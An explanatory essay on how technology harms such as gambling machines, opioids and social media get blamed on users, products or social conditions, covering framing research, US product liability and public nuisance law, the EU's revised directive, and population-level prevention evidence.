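# Structural and product framings of technology harms, and the interventions each produces

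## Locating a harm in the user, the product or society

When people connect a technology with deaths, addiction or illness, they tend to disagree about where the harm comes from. Some locate it in the people who use the technology, some in the way a company designed and sold it, and some in the social and economic conditions around both. Each answer supports different remedies and puts the cost on a different party. Manufacturers, regulators, researchers and courts have argued for decades about where the harm lies in gambling machines and opioid painkillers, for less time about social media, and most recently about AI chatbots.

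In a hypothetical case, a 44-year-old man loses his savings on the gambling machines in a bar near his home and then kills himself. Three reporters write about him.

The first reporter writes that the gambler had suffered from depression since his twenties, had gambled compulsively before, and hid his debts from his wife. A reader will think of counselling, a helpline, and perhaps a register that lets gamblers ask venues to turn them away. The second reporter writes about the machine, which took a new bet every three seconds, played a winning jingle even when he got back less than he had staked, and had no limit on what he could lose in an evening. The obvious remedies are a slower machine, a loss limit enforced by the machine, and damages from the manufacturer. The third writes about the town, where the main employer closed, the mental health clinic closed after it, and the bar is the only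 warm room open after six. A reader of that report will think of bringing back jobs and a clinic.

All three reports could be accurate. They differ in which facts the reporter emphasized, and someone who read only one would probably think of the remedy it points to.

### Framing and causal stories

Communication researchers call this kind of selection framing. The definition that most later work cites comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993). A writer or speaker frames a subject by selecting parts of it and making them "more salient", meaning more noticeable or memorable, to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters treated certain civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the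 remedy. A text need not contain all four elements. Omissions can matter as much as what the text includes because, Entman argued, people do not supply a missing cause or remedy themselves on most public questions.

Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman took his main illustration from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result, but 22% chose it when the description said that 400 people would die.

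That experiment is a slightly misleading guide to arguments about technology, though. "200 saved" and "400 dead" out of 600 describe the same outcome, so the change in wording gave nobody a reason to choose differently. The three reports of the gambler's death contain different claims, for example that the machine's speed increased his losses or that a job would have kept him out of the bar, and evidence can count for or against each. A framing is a description of a problem that selects a cause, a responsible party and a remedy, and it can be right or wrong in a given case. If a framing is convenient for a company or a plaintiff's lawyer, that is a reason to check it.

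The political scientist Deborah Stone looked more closely at the choice of cause. In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", which appeared in Political Science Quarterly (1989), she argued that people in politics compete over causes because a cause, once accepted, gives somebody a duty. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter that draws on her later work, lists the four kinds of story she distinguished:

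- An accidental story puts the harm down to fate or luck. Floods, hurricanes and some ill health belong here.
- In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm. The textbook's examples include companies that put profit ahead of controlling pollution, and cigarette manufacturers.
- A mechanical story has a go-between: a machine, or a person acting like one, carries out what somebody else willed.
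- An inadvertent story involves a deliberate act whose harmful result nobody wanted, through ignorance or carelessness.

Much political effort goes into moving a harm from one kind to another, such as from bad luck to carelessness. If the gambler's death was bad luck, his neighbours may owe his family sympathy, but nobody owes them more. If the manufacturer carelessly failed to study what rapid betting does to people, it may have to change the machine and compensate the family. If it knew and carried on, it may face punishment as well. The manufacturer can reply that the gambler was the careless one. Courts have their own tests for when a design or a missing warning is the maker's fault. Haider-Markel and Joslyn (2001), in *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution*, gave the example of AIDS, which people may understand as a public health issue or as a symptom of declining morals.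 The choice affects which policies people propose, who takes part in making them, and who wins or loses.

### How viewers respond to one person's story

Whether framing changes whom the public holds responsible is an empirical matter, and the political scientist Shanto Iyengar did the best-known work on it. Iyengar (1991), in *Is Anyone Responsible?*, combined an analysis of the content of American television news with field experiments and correlational analysis, covering crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair. He sorted news items into two types. An episodic item follows a particular person or event, such as a single mother in Chicago who cannot afford heating during a cold winter. A thematic item gives the background: trends, institutions, economic conditions. Most of the television reports on poverty that he examined from the late 1980s were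 episodic, as Nisbet recounts in *Food Stamp President?*

For the experiments in *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), Iyengar recruited people from Suffolk County, New York. They filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. He distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it.

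After thematic coverage of crime, poverty and unemployment, viewers tended to blame failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy, according to the summary by Springer and Harwood (2023). After episodic coverage of poverty, they were more likely to blame the poor. The race of the person on screen also mattered. Nisbet reports that white middle-class viewers held individuals more responsible after coverage of black poverty, especially after episodic items about black mothers. Iyengar found that these attributions influenced people's opinions on an issue regardless of their party, political outlook or social position, and that people viewed those they held responsible for causing a problem unfavourably and those they held responsible for solving it favourably.

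Campaigners took this as practical advice. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares a newspaper profile of a 22-year-old from Camden, New Jersey, who had lacked health insurance as a child and again as a working adult, with a report on New Hampshire's whole health care system. It argues that stories about individuals direct attention to fixing the person, while stories about systems direct it to fixing the conditions, and it recommends stories about systems to anyone who wants to change policy.

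Later evidence is mixed. *Political news with a personal touch* (Boukes et al., 2015) reports an experiment in which television news with a human-interest story made viewers assign more responsibility to the government, which in turn lowered their support for spending cuts on the issue. Iyengar's work would predict the opposite. *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (Boukes, 2022) matched a large analysis of Dutch news about the 2009–2015 economic crisis with a panel survey of 3,270 people. Those who saw more episodic coverage blamed individual citizens less, which also conflicts with Iyengar's findings. The results for politicians agreed with Iyengar's, since people blamed them less after episodic news and more after thematic news, but this held mainly among people with right-wing economic views. *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis by Amsalem and Zoizner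 of 138 experiments on political framing of all types, finds that framing effects are real but limited.

A personal story does not reliably make people blame the person. A story about a neighbour who lost her job in a banking crisis probably works differently from one about a man who gambled, because the neighbour did nothing that a viewer could blame her for. Iyengar's two types also have no obvious place for a product. A report about one dead gambler that dwells on the speed of the machine is episodic, but it directs blame at the manufacturer. Many product lawsuits have this form, with a named victim and a named product.

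### The three framings

The dispute over technology therefore needs three categories where Iyengar's experiments used two.

- The user framing is the claim that a harm comes from how certain people use a product, so that they should change or be helped.
- The product framing is the claim that a harm comes from how a product is designed, sold or described, so that its maker should change it or pay.
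- The structural framing is the claim that a harm comes from social or market conditions that no single product or user controls.

The user framing can be sympathetic or harsh. A doctor who wants more treatment places for addicted gamblers is using it, and so is a columnist who tells them to show some willpower. The product framing covers advertising and warnings as well as engineering, so it can apply to a drug that works as its chemists intended if the company misdescribed the risks.

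The word "structural" is the most confusing term because people use it in two senses. It can refer to social conditions such as unemployment, poverty, isolation and a lack of health care, which public health researchers study as social determinants of health. It can also refer to the market, where firms compete for the same customers, the heaviest users bring in a large part of the revenue, and a firm that makes its product safer on its own may lose those users to a rival. Both senses fit the definition because no single product or user determines either kind of condition.

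The social and market senses of "structural" lead to opposite policies for firms. If unemployment explains the gambler's death, the manufacturer bears little responsibility, and the government should leave the machines alone and spend money on work and care. If competition explains it, a lawsuit against one manufacturer will achieve little, because another company's machine will soon replace the one removed. The government would have to bind every firm at once, for example with a maximum betting speed for all machines. The market sense thus supports heavier regulation of an industry than the product framing does, while the social sense supports lighter regulation or none. An executive who calls a harm "structural" could mean either.

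### Why "product or society?" is often a false choice

When causes produce a harm only in combination, attributing more of the harm to the product does not leave less to attribute to society, though people often argue about the three framings as if it did.

Suppose that 1,000 people die, and that each death required both a vulnerable person and a dangerous product. Removing either the vulnerability or the product would have prevented all 1,000 deaths, so each accounts for 100% of them, and the two shares add up to 200%. Epidemiologists call such a share an attributable fraction, and attributable fractions need not sum to 100%.

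Real cases are usually mixed. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 deaths needed only the vulnerability, 100 needed only the product, and 700 needed both. Removing the vulnerability would prevent 900 deaths (90%), and removing the product would prevent 800 (80%). These shares add up to 170% because the 700 deaths that needed both are counted in each.

The shares can also add up to less than the total harm. If either of two products would have killed the same people, removing only one saves nobody, because the victims switch to the other. Each product's share is then zero, though removing both would prevent every death.

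| What the 1,000 deaths needed | Deaths prevented by removing the first cause | Deaths prevented by removing the second | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vulnerability and product | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200% |
| 200 vulnerability only, 100 product only, 700 both | 900 | 800 | 170% |
| Either of two products | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The product's share of a harm can therefore exceed 40% even if poverty explains 60% of it, and social conditions can still contribute when the product was necessary in every case. The last row describes substitution, which manufacturers and drug policy researchers both raise as an objection to product restrictions, sometimes correctly.

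Knowing exactly what caused a harm does not settle who is to blame or which remedy would prevent the most harm for its cost. Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have done, and what they owed to others, so a manufacturer may not be to blame for deaths it caused if nobody could have foreseen them. The best remedy need not involve whoever is to blame. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash, but a crash barrier may still be the cheapest way to save the next passenger. Similarly, a legislature could require a loss limit on gambling machines while believing that gamblers are responsible for their own debts, or pay for clinics while believing that the manufacturer behaved disgracefully. Some critics think that a small remedy such as a helpline makes a larger one less likely, which would make remedies harder to compare.

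Arguments go wrong when someone answers one of these questions and assumes the others are settled. Even if the user is to blame for choosing to play, a slower machine might save lives. Someone who shows that the product caused the deaths still has to show that the maker should pay.

### Gambling machines, opioids and social media

Gambling machines (slot machines and their electronic successors) let a person bet every few seconds for hours. The industry and many clinicians have located the harm in a minority of "problem gamblers". Critics instead point to the speed, sounds and near misses that designers build into the machines.

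Opioids are a class of painkillers that includes morphine, heroin and the prescription drug OxyContin, which the American company Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Several hundred thousand Americans have since died of opioid overdoses, at first mainly from prescription pills and later from heroin and illegally made fentanyl. Some researchers attribute the epidemic chiefly to the supply of the drugs, and others to economic and social decline in the places where people took them.

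Social media platforms such as Instagram and TikTok choose what each user sees and earn money mainly from advertising, which gives them a reason to keep users' attention. Parents, school districts and state governments have sued the companies over young people's mental health. Researchers still disagree about how much of the harm the platforms cause.

These histories are useful to compare because serious people have defended all three framings in each, and each has run long enough to show which measures governments adopted, weakened or refused. Their differences also help to separate possible explanations. No one doubts that an opioid overdose can kill, but the average effect of social media on teenagers is in dispute. Governments tax gambling machines, so they have a stake in players' losses. Opioids have an essential medical use, so an outright ban was never realistic. In the United States,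 constitutional protection of speech limits what legislatures can require of social media companies.

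## What counts as a defective product, and what a court can order

If the gambler's family in the hypothetical case sued the company that made the machine, they would be turning the product framing into a legal claim that they had to prove. State law governs most such claims in the United States. A plaintiff must generally show that the thing was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused an injury, and that courts award damages for that kind of injury.

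An injury alone does not prove that a product was defective, because products that work as they should can still hurt people. Open Casebook, a collection of online textbooks for law students, gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bike shop in a car with no apparent defect.

On the other hand, the plaintiff need not show that the manufacturer was careless. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes "Restatements" of the law that courts often follow. Its 1965 rule made sellers liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken all possible care. The vast majority of states adopted it, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an online law textbook. Lawyers call this strict liability. The Institute's 1998 Restatement sorted defects into three kinds, and the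 examples here come from the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978):

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes.
- A design defect is a flaw in the design of a whole product line that makes it unreasonably dangerous. The court's example was an earthmover built without rear-view mirrors.
- A failure to warn is a maker's failure to tell users of a risk it knew or should have known. One telescope came with inadequate instructions for fitting its sun filter.

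If a faulty chip made a gambling machine pay out less than its makers intended, the machine would have a manufacturing defect. Its speed and jingles are the same on every unit, so any defect in those would be a design defect.

### Two tests for a bad design

An inspector can find a manufacturing defect by comparing the broken unit with the plans. That comparison cannot reveal a design defect, because the flaw is in the plans, so courts have needed other tests. *Barker* set out the two main ones.

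In August 1970 Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, which weighed more than eight tons, on a sloping building site in Santa Cruz. His co-workers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a piece of falling lumber struck him. Barker blamed the loader, which had no stabilizing arms, seat belt or roll bar, and had a levelling lever that an operator could easily knock. The manufacturer said that Barker was inexperienced, had taken the loader onto ground too steep for it, and had not set the lever's lock or the hand brake. The jury sided with the manufacturer, ten to two.

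The California Supreme Court overturned the verdict, partly because the trial judge had told the jury to consider only the loader's "intended use". The court held that manufacturers also have to answer for uses they could reasonably foresee. Manufacturers can foresee many user mistakes, so a mistake is not automatically a defence to a product claim.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use. The test works well for a ladder that collapses, but badly where consumers expect danger or don't know how safe the product could be. The California court had already held that a lawnmower manufacturer could not escape liability on the ground that the unguarded hole in its mower was plain to see. Gamblers know that they will probably lose money, but few could say how fast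 they would lose it on a reasonably safe gambling machine.

The risk-utility test (the court wrote "risk-benefit") compares the dangers of a design with its advantages. A jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it would cost, and how it would disadvantage users. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, because, the court reasoned, manufacturers hold most of the technical information. The 1998 Restatement is less favorable to plaintiffs. It treats a design as defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and it appears to require the plaintiff to propose one, which is partly why it has been controversial. Texas courts require proof of a safer alternative.

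A plaintiff can also sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Much of the evidence is the same, but the jury judges the manufacturer's conduct in a negligence case and the product itself in a strict liability case. A careful company with a defective design could win on the negligence claim and still lose on strict liability.

### A worked example

Suppose an app has a feature that some people think is dangerous. Removing it would cost $0.50 per user a year, counting the engineering work and users' lost enjoyment. Each user has a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an injury that costs $20,000, so the expected cost of injuries is $20,000 ÷ 10,000, or $2.00 per user a year.

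If the feature causes all of those injuries, removing it saves $2.00 and costs $0.50, so the design fails the risk-utility test. If it causes only a tenth of them, removing it saves $0.20 and still costs $0.50, so the design passes. The result depends on the estimated share of the injuries that the feature causes, and the break-even point is 25%.

| Share of injuries that removing the feature would prevent | Injuries prevented a year, per million users | Saving per user | Result at a cost of $0.50 |
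|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | $2.00 | Design fails |
| 60% | 60 | $1.20 | Design fails |
| 30% | 30 | $0.60 | Design fails |
| 10% | 10 | $0.20 | Design passes |

Juries seldom get numbers this clear, but the example shows why lawyers on both sides spend so much on expert witnesses about causation. Causal shares need not sum to 100%, so a company cannot lower its share just by showing that users' loneliness also contributed. It has to show that the injuries would have happened anyway.

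In a civil case, a plaintiff must normally show that the defect more likely than not caused their own injury. In the 30% row, the feature causes 30 of the 100 injuries each year, but if nobody can tell which 30, there is only a 30% chance that it caused any particular person's injury. No individual could therefore win on the statistics alone, even though the design is defective. They would need evidence about their own case, such as messages or the timing of events.

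### Public nuisance, or suing over a population

Public nuisance law gives a government a way to sue over the total, so it has less need to know which 30. *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (Kendrick, 2023) cites the usual definition of a public nuisance, "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". That right can be as broad as public health.

The doctrine began in medieval England, where the Crown used it to clear obstructions from roads and waterways. It spread to other harms that affected the public as a whole. In 1752 a man asked a court to stop his neighbour from running a "hospital" where people deliberately caught smallpox to gain lifelong immunity. The court refused, saying this was a matter for the attorney general. In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone included gaming-houses and lotteries in his list of common nuisances.

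Modern American officials have used the same form of suit against manufacturers. Kendrick credits it with pushing the tobacco companies to settle with the states for $246 billion in the 1990s, and says it was central to more than 3,000 opioid lawsuits. Officials tried it hundreds of other times, including over handguns, lead and predatory lending, and mostly failed. If a government wins, the court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance, which means ending it or paying to end it.

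Critics say that this stretches a claim about a product into a claim about society. The American Law Institute's 2020 Restatement on economic harm excludes such suits over tobacco, guns and lead paint, and recommends ordinary product liability law for dangerous products. Merrill's *The New Public Nuisance* (2023), a reply to Kendrick, argues that the definition of public nuisance is so vague that it amounts to a Rorschach blot. Merrill asks whether a convenience store is a nuisance because its soft drinks contribute to childhood obesity, or a phone manufacturer because drivers look at their phones. He would leave such questions to legislatures. He also argues that many parties contribute to a problem like opioid addiction, including doctors, smugglers and regulators (who are generally immune from suit), and that governments sue only the ones with money.

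Kendrick replies that courts have treated harmful products as nuisances for centuries. A list of nuisances from the 1660s included butchers and brewers who sold goods unfit for consumption. She adds that people who create a risk commonly acquire duties because of it. She accepts that nuisance law is not an ideal way to regulate an industry, but thinks it has a place where regulators have failed.

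Merrill's point about many causes is serious, because a court still needs a causal estimate in a nuisance suit. If it makes one company pay for a whole social problem, it has in effect set that company's share at 100%. Judges disagree about how far the doctrine goes. The Oklahoma Supreme Court (2021) held that making, marketing and selling opioids was not a public nuisance. But in August 2026, a New Mexico court ruling on the state's nuisance claim ordered Meta to fund a $567 million programme (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*).

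### Product or service, design or speech

Product liability law grew up around physical goods, and technology companies have argued that it does not apply to them because they provide services. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe how courts have got round the argument. Judges look at one feature at a time and consider whether it works like something product law already covers, such as a default setting or a safety mechanism. A plaintiff can then go ahead without a general ruling that software is a product. A federal judge in Florida took this approach to a chatbot in 2025, allowing claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed, according to Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*

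The line between design and expression matters because two American laws protect expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a platform, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. The protection does not cover material the company creates itself.

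The First Amendment to the Constitution limits the power of every part of government, including the courts, to punish or compel speech. Unlike Section 230, it can protect a company's own words, and Congress cannot repeal it by statute. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, lists several First Amendment defences against nuisance suits, including the protection of editorial judgment and the rules against compelled speech and against orders that block speech in advance. A company can invoke the compelled-speech rule against a mandatory warning, and may describe the ranking of posts in a feed as editorial judgment, though that description is disputed when an algorithm does the ranking.

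### Lemmon v. Snap

On 28 May 2017 three young men aged 17, 17 and 20 died in Wisconsin when their car reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road at about 113 and hit a tree. Minutes before the crash the front-seat passenger, Landen Brown, had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. Snapchat also gave users trophies without telling them how to earn them, and many suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles per hour would earn one.

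The parents of Brown and of Hunter Morby, who was in the back seat, sued the app's maker, Snap, for negligent design. They alleged that Snap knew or should have known about the danger from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the dismissal in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021).

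The appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply because Snap had allegedly broken a manufacturer's duty to avoid designs that pose an unreasonable risk. Publishing, by contrast, means reviewing, editing, and accepting or withdrawing what other people write. Snap could have met the manufacturer's duty without changing anything its users posted, and Snap itself had built both the filter and the trophies.

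In a footnote, the court added that the parents could not have blamed Snap for publishing other users' pictures of themselves speeding, even if those pictures had encouraged the boys. This complicates the case, because the parents could sue only over the company's design, which probably worked together with users' content. A speed filter is exciting mainly because friends will see the result.

Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, read the decision in two ways. On the broad reading, Section 230 never applies to a claim of defective design. On the narrow reading, which he thought more likely, it still applies when the alleged defect causes harm by producing third-party content, and he expected that to cover most lawsuits. The digital rights group EFF also emphasizes that the parents' claim did not depend on anything users posted. The two readings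 disagree about whether Section 230 applies to a design claim against an app that recommends one user's dangerous video to another.

The appeals court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash. In March 2022 the trial judge ruled that the parents had adequately alleged that it did. Goldman, in *Does Snapchat’s Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?*, quotes the judge's view that the filter had realistically no purpose except to encourage people to travel fast and record it. Snap had suggested that people might use it on a Ferris wheel. Both rulings came before any trial, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither is evidence that the filter killed anyone, and a jury could still have blamed the driver.

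Snap would probably still have done badly under the risk-utility test. Its spokeswoman said that users barely used the feature, according to NPR's *Snapchat Ends 'Speed Filter' That Critics Say Encouraged Reckless Driving* (2021), and the company had at some point capped the driving speed that users could share at 35 miles per hour, so a safer version was clearly feasible. A feature worth so little can fail the test even if it causes only a small share of the crashes. Many people like their recommendation feeds, so a plaintiff who challenges one needs to show that it causes a larger share of the harm, or that an alternative design gives up little of the feed's value.

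### What a lawsuit can and cannot produce

A successful product claim, or sometimes just the threat of one, can lead to several kinds of change:

- Damages compensate the people who sued. They also make the dangerous design more expensive for the company to keep.
- Warnings are cheap, and companies often add them first. Snap attached a "Don't Snap and drive" message to the filter, which the parents said did not work.
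- Redesign usually comes from the company's wish to avoid the next lawsuit, since a private plaintiff mostly asks for money. Snap dropped the Speed Filter in June 2021, eight years after introducing it and a month after the appeals court's ruling, though it gave low use as the reason.
- Recalls of physical goods generally go through regulators, but evidence from lawsuits can prompt them. A software company can withdraw a feature with an update.
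- Internal documents come out because each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a company may have to hand over its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments even in a case that it later wins.

Treatment is harder to get. Damages can pay for a plaintiff's own therapy, but not for a clinic for people who never sued. Public nuisance claims are the main exception. The New Mexico court's order against Meta included $420 million for treatment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The judge also told Meta to improve how it estimates or verifies users' ages (age assurance) but declined, because of Section 230 and the First Amendment, to make it change its algorithms.

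A product lawsuit will not reopen the main employer in the gambler's town, because the closure was not a product defect. A judgment also does not bind companies that were not in court, so a jury cannot set the industry-wide rule needed to fix a problem that is "structural" in the market sense.

### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some of the questions that American courts are deciding case by case. Its *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It keeps liability without fault, extends it to AI and other software, and lets people recover damages for psychological harm, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. Because the directive covers software, European claimants will not have to argue that an app is a product.

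The claimant will also find it easier to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose documents and to present them in an understandable form. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal link to the harm, a court can presume either one, and the company then has to rebut the presumption. In the worked example, a claimant who could not establish whether the feature caused 10% or 30% of the injuries might still have a case, and the company would have a strong reason to produce its own data.

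The new rules cover products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This could matter a good deal for apps already in use, because companies update software so often.

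Each of the 27 member states also has to write the directive into national law by the same date, and many were behind. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no publicly known progress, including Spain and Greece. States generally may not make the rules stricter or looser, but they have some choices. The most notable is whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is normally available, but Finland will not allow it.

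## What a structural explanation claims, and what it can justify

Product liability law, in Europe as in America, needs a defective product and a company to answer for it. The third reporter in the gambler's case named neither. That report put the death down to the loss of the town's main employer and its clinic, and the argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. Harm varies with conditions that people did not choose, such as poverty or a lack of health care.
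2. If this product vanished, the same conditions would produce about as much harm through some other product.
3. Therefore the way to reduce the harm is to change the conditions.

A gambling machine manufacturer could accept the first premise and still need to fix a dangerous machine. Only the second premise implies that the product is not to blame. Even with both premises, the conclusion depends on a further assumption, that somebody can change the conditions without too great a burden.

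Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) gives American death rates for 2005 among people aged 25 to 64. Among men with less than 12 years of education, 821 per 100,000 died, compared with 249 among men with more than 12 years. The figures for women were 472 and 165.

Illness can also make people poor, so a gap like this does not prove that poverty causes illness. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (Link and Phelan, 1995) describes ways to address this problem. For example, Hamilton and colleagues compared car workers whose plant had closed with workers at a plant that stayed open. The laid-off workers were more likely to suffer mentally, and their mental health is very unlikely to have caused the closure. Causation does sometimes run the other way, as in research in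 Israel which suggested that schizophrenia tends to push people down the social scale.

### Would another product take its place?

A grading curve shows what the second premise would look like if it were completely true. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, borrows the example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes the best final exam, which explains why she gets the A and her classmate Bob does not. The curve explains why the class has exactly one A, which would go to someone else if Mary dropped out.

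Nobody fixes the number of gambling deaths in advance, so the second premise needs evidence. If the number were fixed, removing a machine would only change who died, or how.

Link and Phelan make the best theoretical case for structural explanations. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that sanitation and immunization had removed most of the reasons why poorer Americans fell ill more often, and wrongly concluded that they no longer did. Smoking, diet and exercise had replaced bad sanitation as links between poverty and disease, because richer people were better able to learn about the new risks and avoid them. Link and Phelan call poverty a "fundamental cause" of disease, meaning that it limits people's access to money, knowledge, power and social connections, which help against almost any danger. They add that the theory would not apply in a world without new diseases, risks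 or treatments, where blocking the known links would shrink the health gap between rich and poor.

But it was the gap between groups that persisted, and a gap can persist while deaths fall. If deaths fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000 among the poor and from 10 to 5 among the rich, the poor still die at twice the rate of the rich, but the death rate in each group has halved. So the theory doesn't justify a manufacturer's claim that withdrawing its product would save nobody.

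Measuring total harm after a product disappears tests the second premise directly. If a ban prevents 100 deaths from one product and deaths from its substitutes rise by 30, substitution is 30% and the ban saves 70 people. In its full form, the premise requires substitution of about 100%. Substitution can exceed 100% if people move to something more dangerous, as some prescription opioid users did when they turned to heroin.

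Suicide prevention offers some of the clearest tests, because governments have removed common methods from whole countries. Sri Lanka banned three pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports that suicides by other methods then rose, but by much less than pesticide suicides fell, and that total suicides declined by 21% from 2011 to 2015. Britain switched its household gas during the 1960s from coal gas, which could produce lethal carbon monoxide, to natural gas. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that the national suicide rate fell by about 30% and that other methods did not rise to compensate. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, however, describes a rise in overdose deaths in England and Wales, mostly among women and younger men.

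Barriers on bridges had more mixed results. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, cites an 86% fall in suicides by jumping at sites with barriers and a 44% rise at sites without them, for a net fall of 28%. The review notes that long-running trends in other methods can distort such comparisons, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Still, studies usually find that substitution is well short of 100%.

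That does not settle the question for gambling or drugs. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* points out that how much of a restriction's benefit is lost to substitution depends on how lethal the old and new methods are and how determined the person is. A suicidal crisis may pass before the person finds another method, but a compulsive gambler has years to find another game. According to *A comparative study of industry responses to government consultations*, British alcohol and gambling companies have told their government that restrictions would push customers towards unsupervised drinking or offshore gambling sites. They may be right in some cases, but they only sometimes offered evidence.

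To confirm the premise for gambling machines, researchers would have to remove or restrict the machines in some places and find that total gambling losses, debts and suicides stayed about level relative to similar places that kept them. They should also see a matching rise in other kinds of gambling among the same sort of people. If the totals fell and stayed down for several years, the premise would be false for those machines.

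### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and a neighbour does not, from the causes of incidence, which explain why a whole population has a high or low rate of illness. This distinction shows how people can study a harm carefully and still miss a cause that everyone shares.

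Rose compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. Individuals varied about as much within each group, perhaps mainly for genetic reasons. But high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads, and a perfect account of why some Londoners had higher readings than others would not explain that difference between the groups. He also imagined a country where everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Any study there would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, since only people's susceptibility would vary.

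Gambling research can run into the same problem. If every machine in a country takes a bet every three seconds, a comparison of addicted and unaddicted players may reveal the effects of depression, impulsiveness and family history, but not of speed. The results would seem to support the user framing even if speed caused most of the addiction. A product feature, like a social condition, can therefore be a cause of incidence.

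Each kind of cause has its own kind of prevention. A high-risk strategy finds and helps susceptible people, while a population strategy lowers everyone's risk. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of serious gambling harm and 99,000 each have a 0.5% risk. The first group would have 100 cases and the second would have 495.

| Measure | Cases prevented among the 1,000 | Cases prevented among the 99,000 | Total |
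|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk of the high-risk group | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Cut everyone's risk by a fifth | 20 | 99 | 119 |

Even a perfect treatment for the high-risk group would prevent only 100 cases. A measure for everyone would match the 50 prevented cases in the first row if it cut risk by 8.4%. If help for the high-risk group costs $2,000 per person, each prevented case costs $40,000, and the measure for everyone is better value if it costs less than $47.60 per person.

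But low-risk people have little reason to welcome it. Their risk falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, so 999 in every 1,000 gain nothing. Rose called this the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues that the high-risk strategy is more intuitive and therefore gives prevention an "individualising pull".

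Even a small harm can cancel a benefit this small. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial in which a cholesterol drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although only about one patient in 1,000 had a fatal complication each year. He thought removing an unnatural exposure was safer than adding a new treatment. Slowing a machine down is closer to removing an exposure.

Whether the paradox holds depends on the size of each group and its level of risk. If the 1,000 high-risk people had a 60% risk, halving it would prevent 300 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent 219. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives alcohol as a case where the paradox holds, because moderate drinkers are so numerous that they account for most of the burden of disease.

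### Social and commercial determinants

Public health researchers have developed both the social and the market senses of "structural". The social determinants of health include income, housing, schooling and access to care. The commercial determinants are the ways companies and markets affect health.

Dasgupta, Beletsky and Ciccarone (2018), in *Opioid Crisis*, apply the social version to opioids. They criticize what they call the "vector model", which blames the drugs and whoever supplies them. They accept that supply was a key factor but argue that economic and social upheaval fundamentally fuelled the crisis, a view close to that of research on "deaths of despair". Their remedies include economic development and easier access to methadone and buprenorphine, two medicines for opioid addiction.

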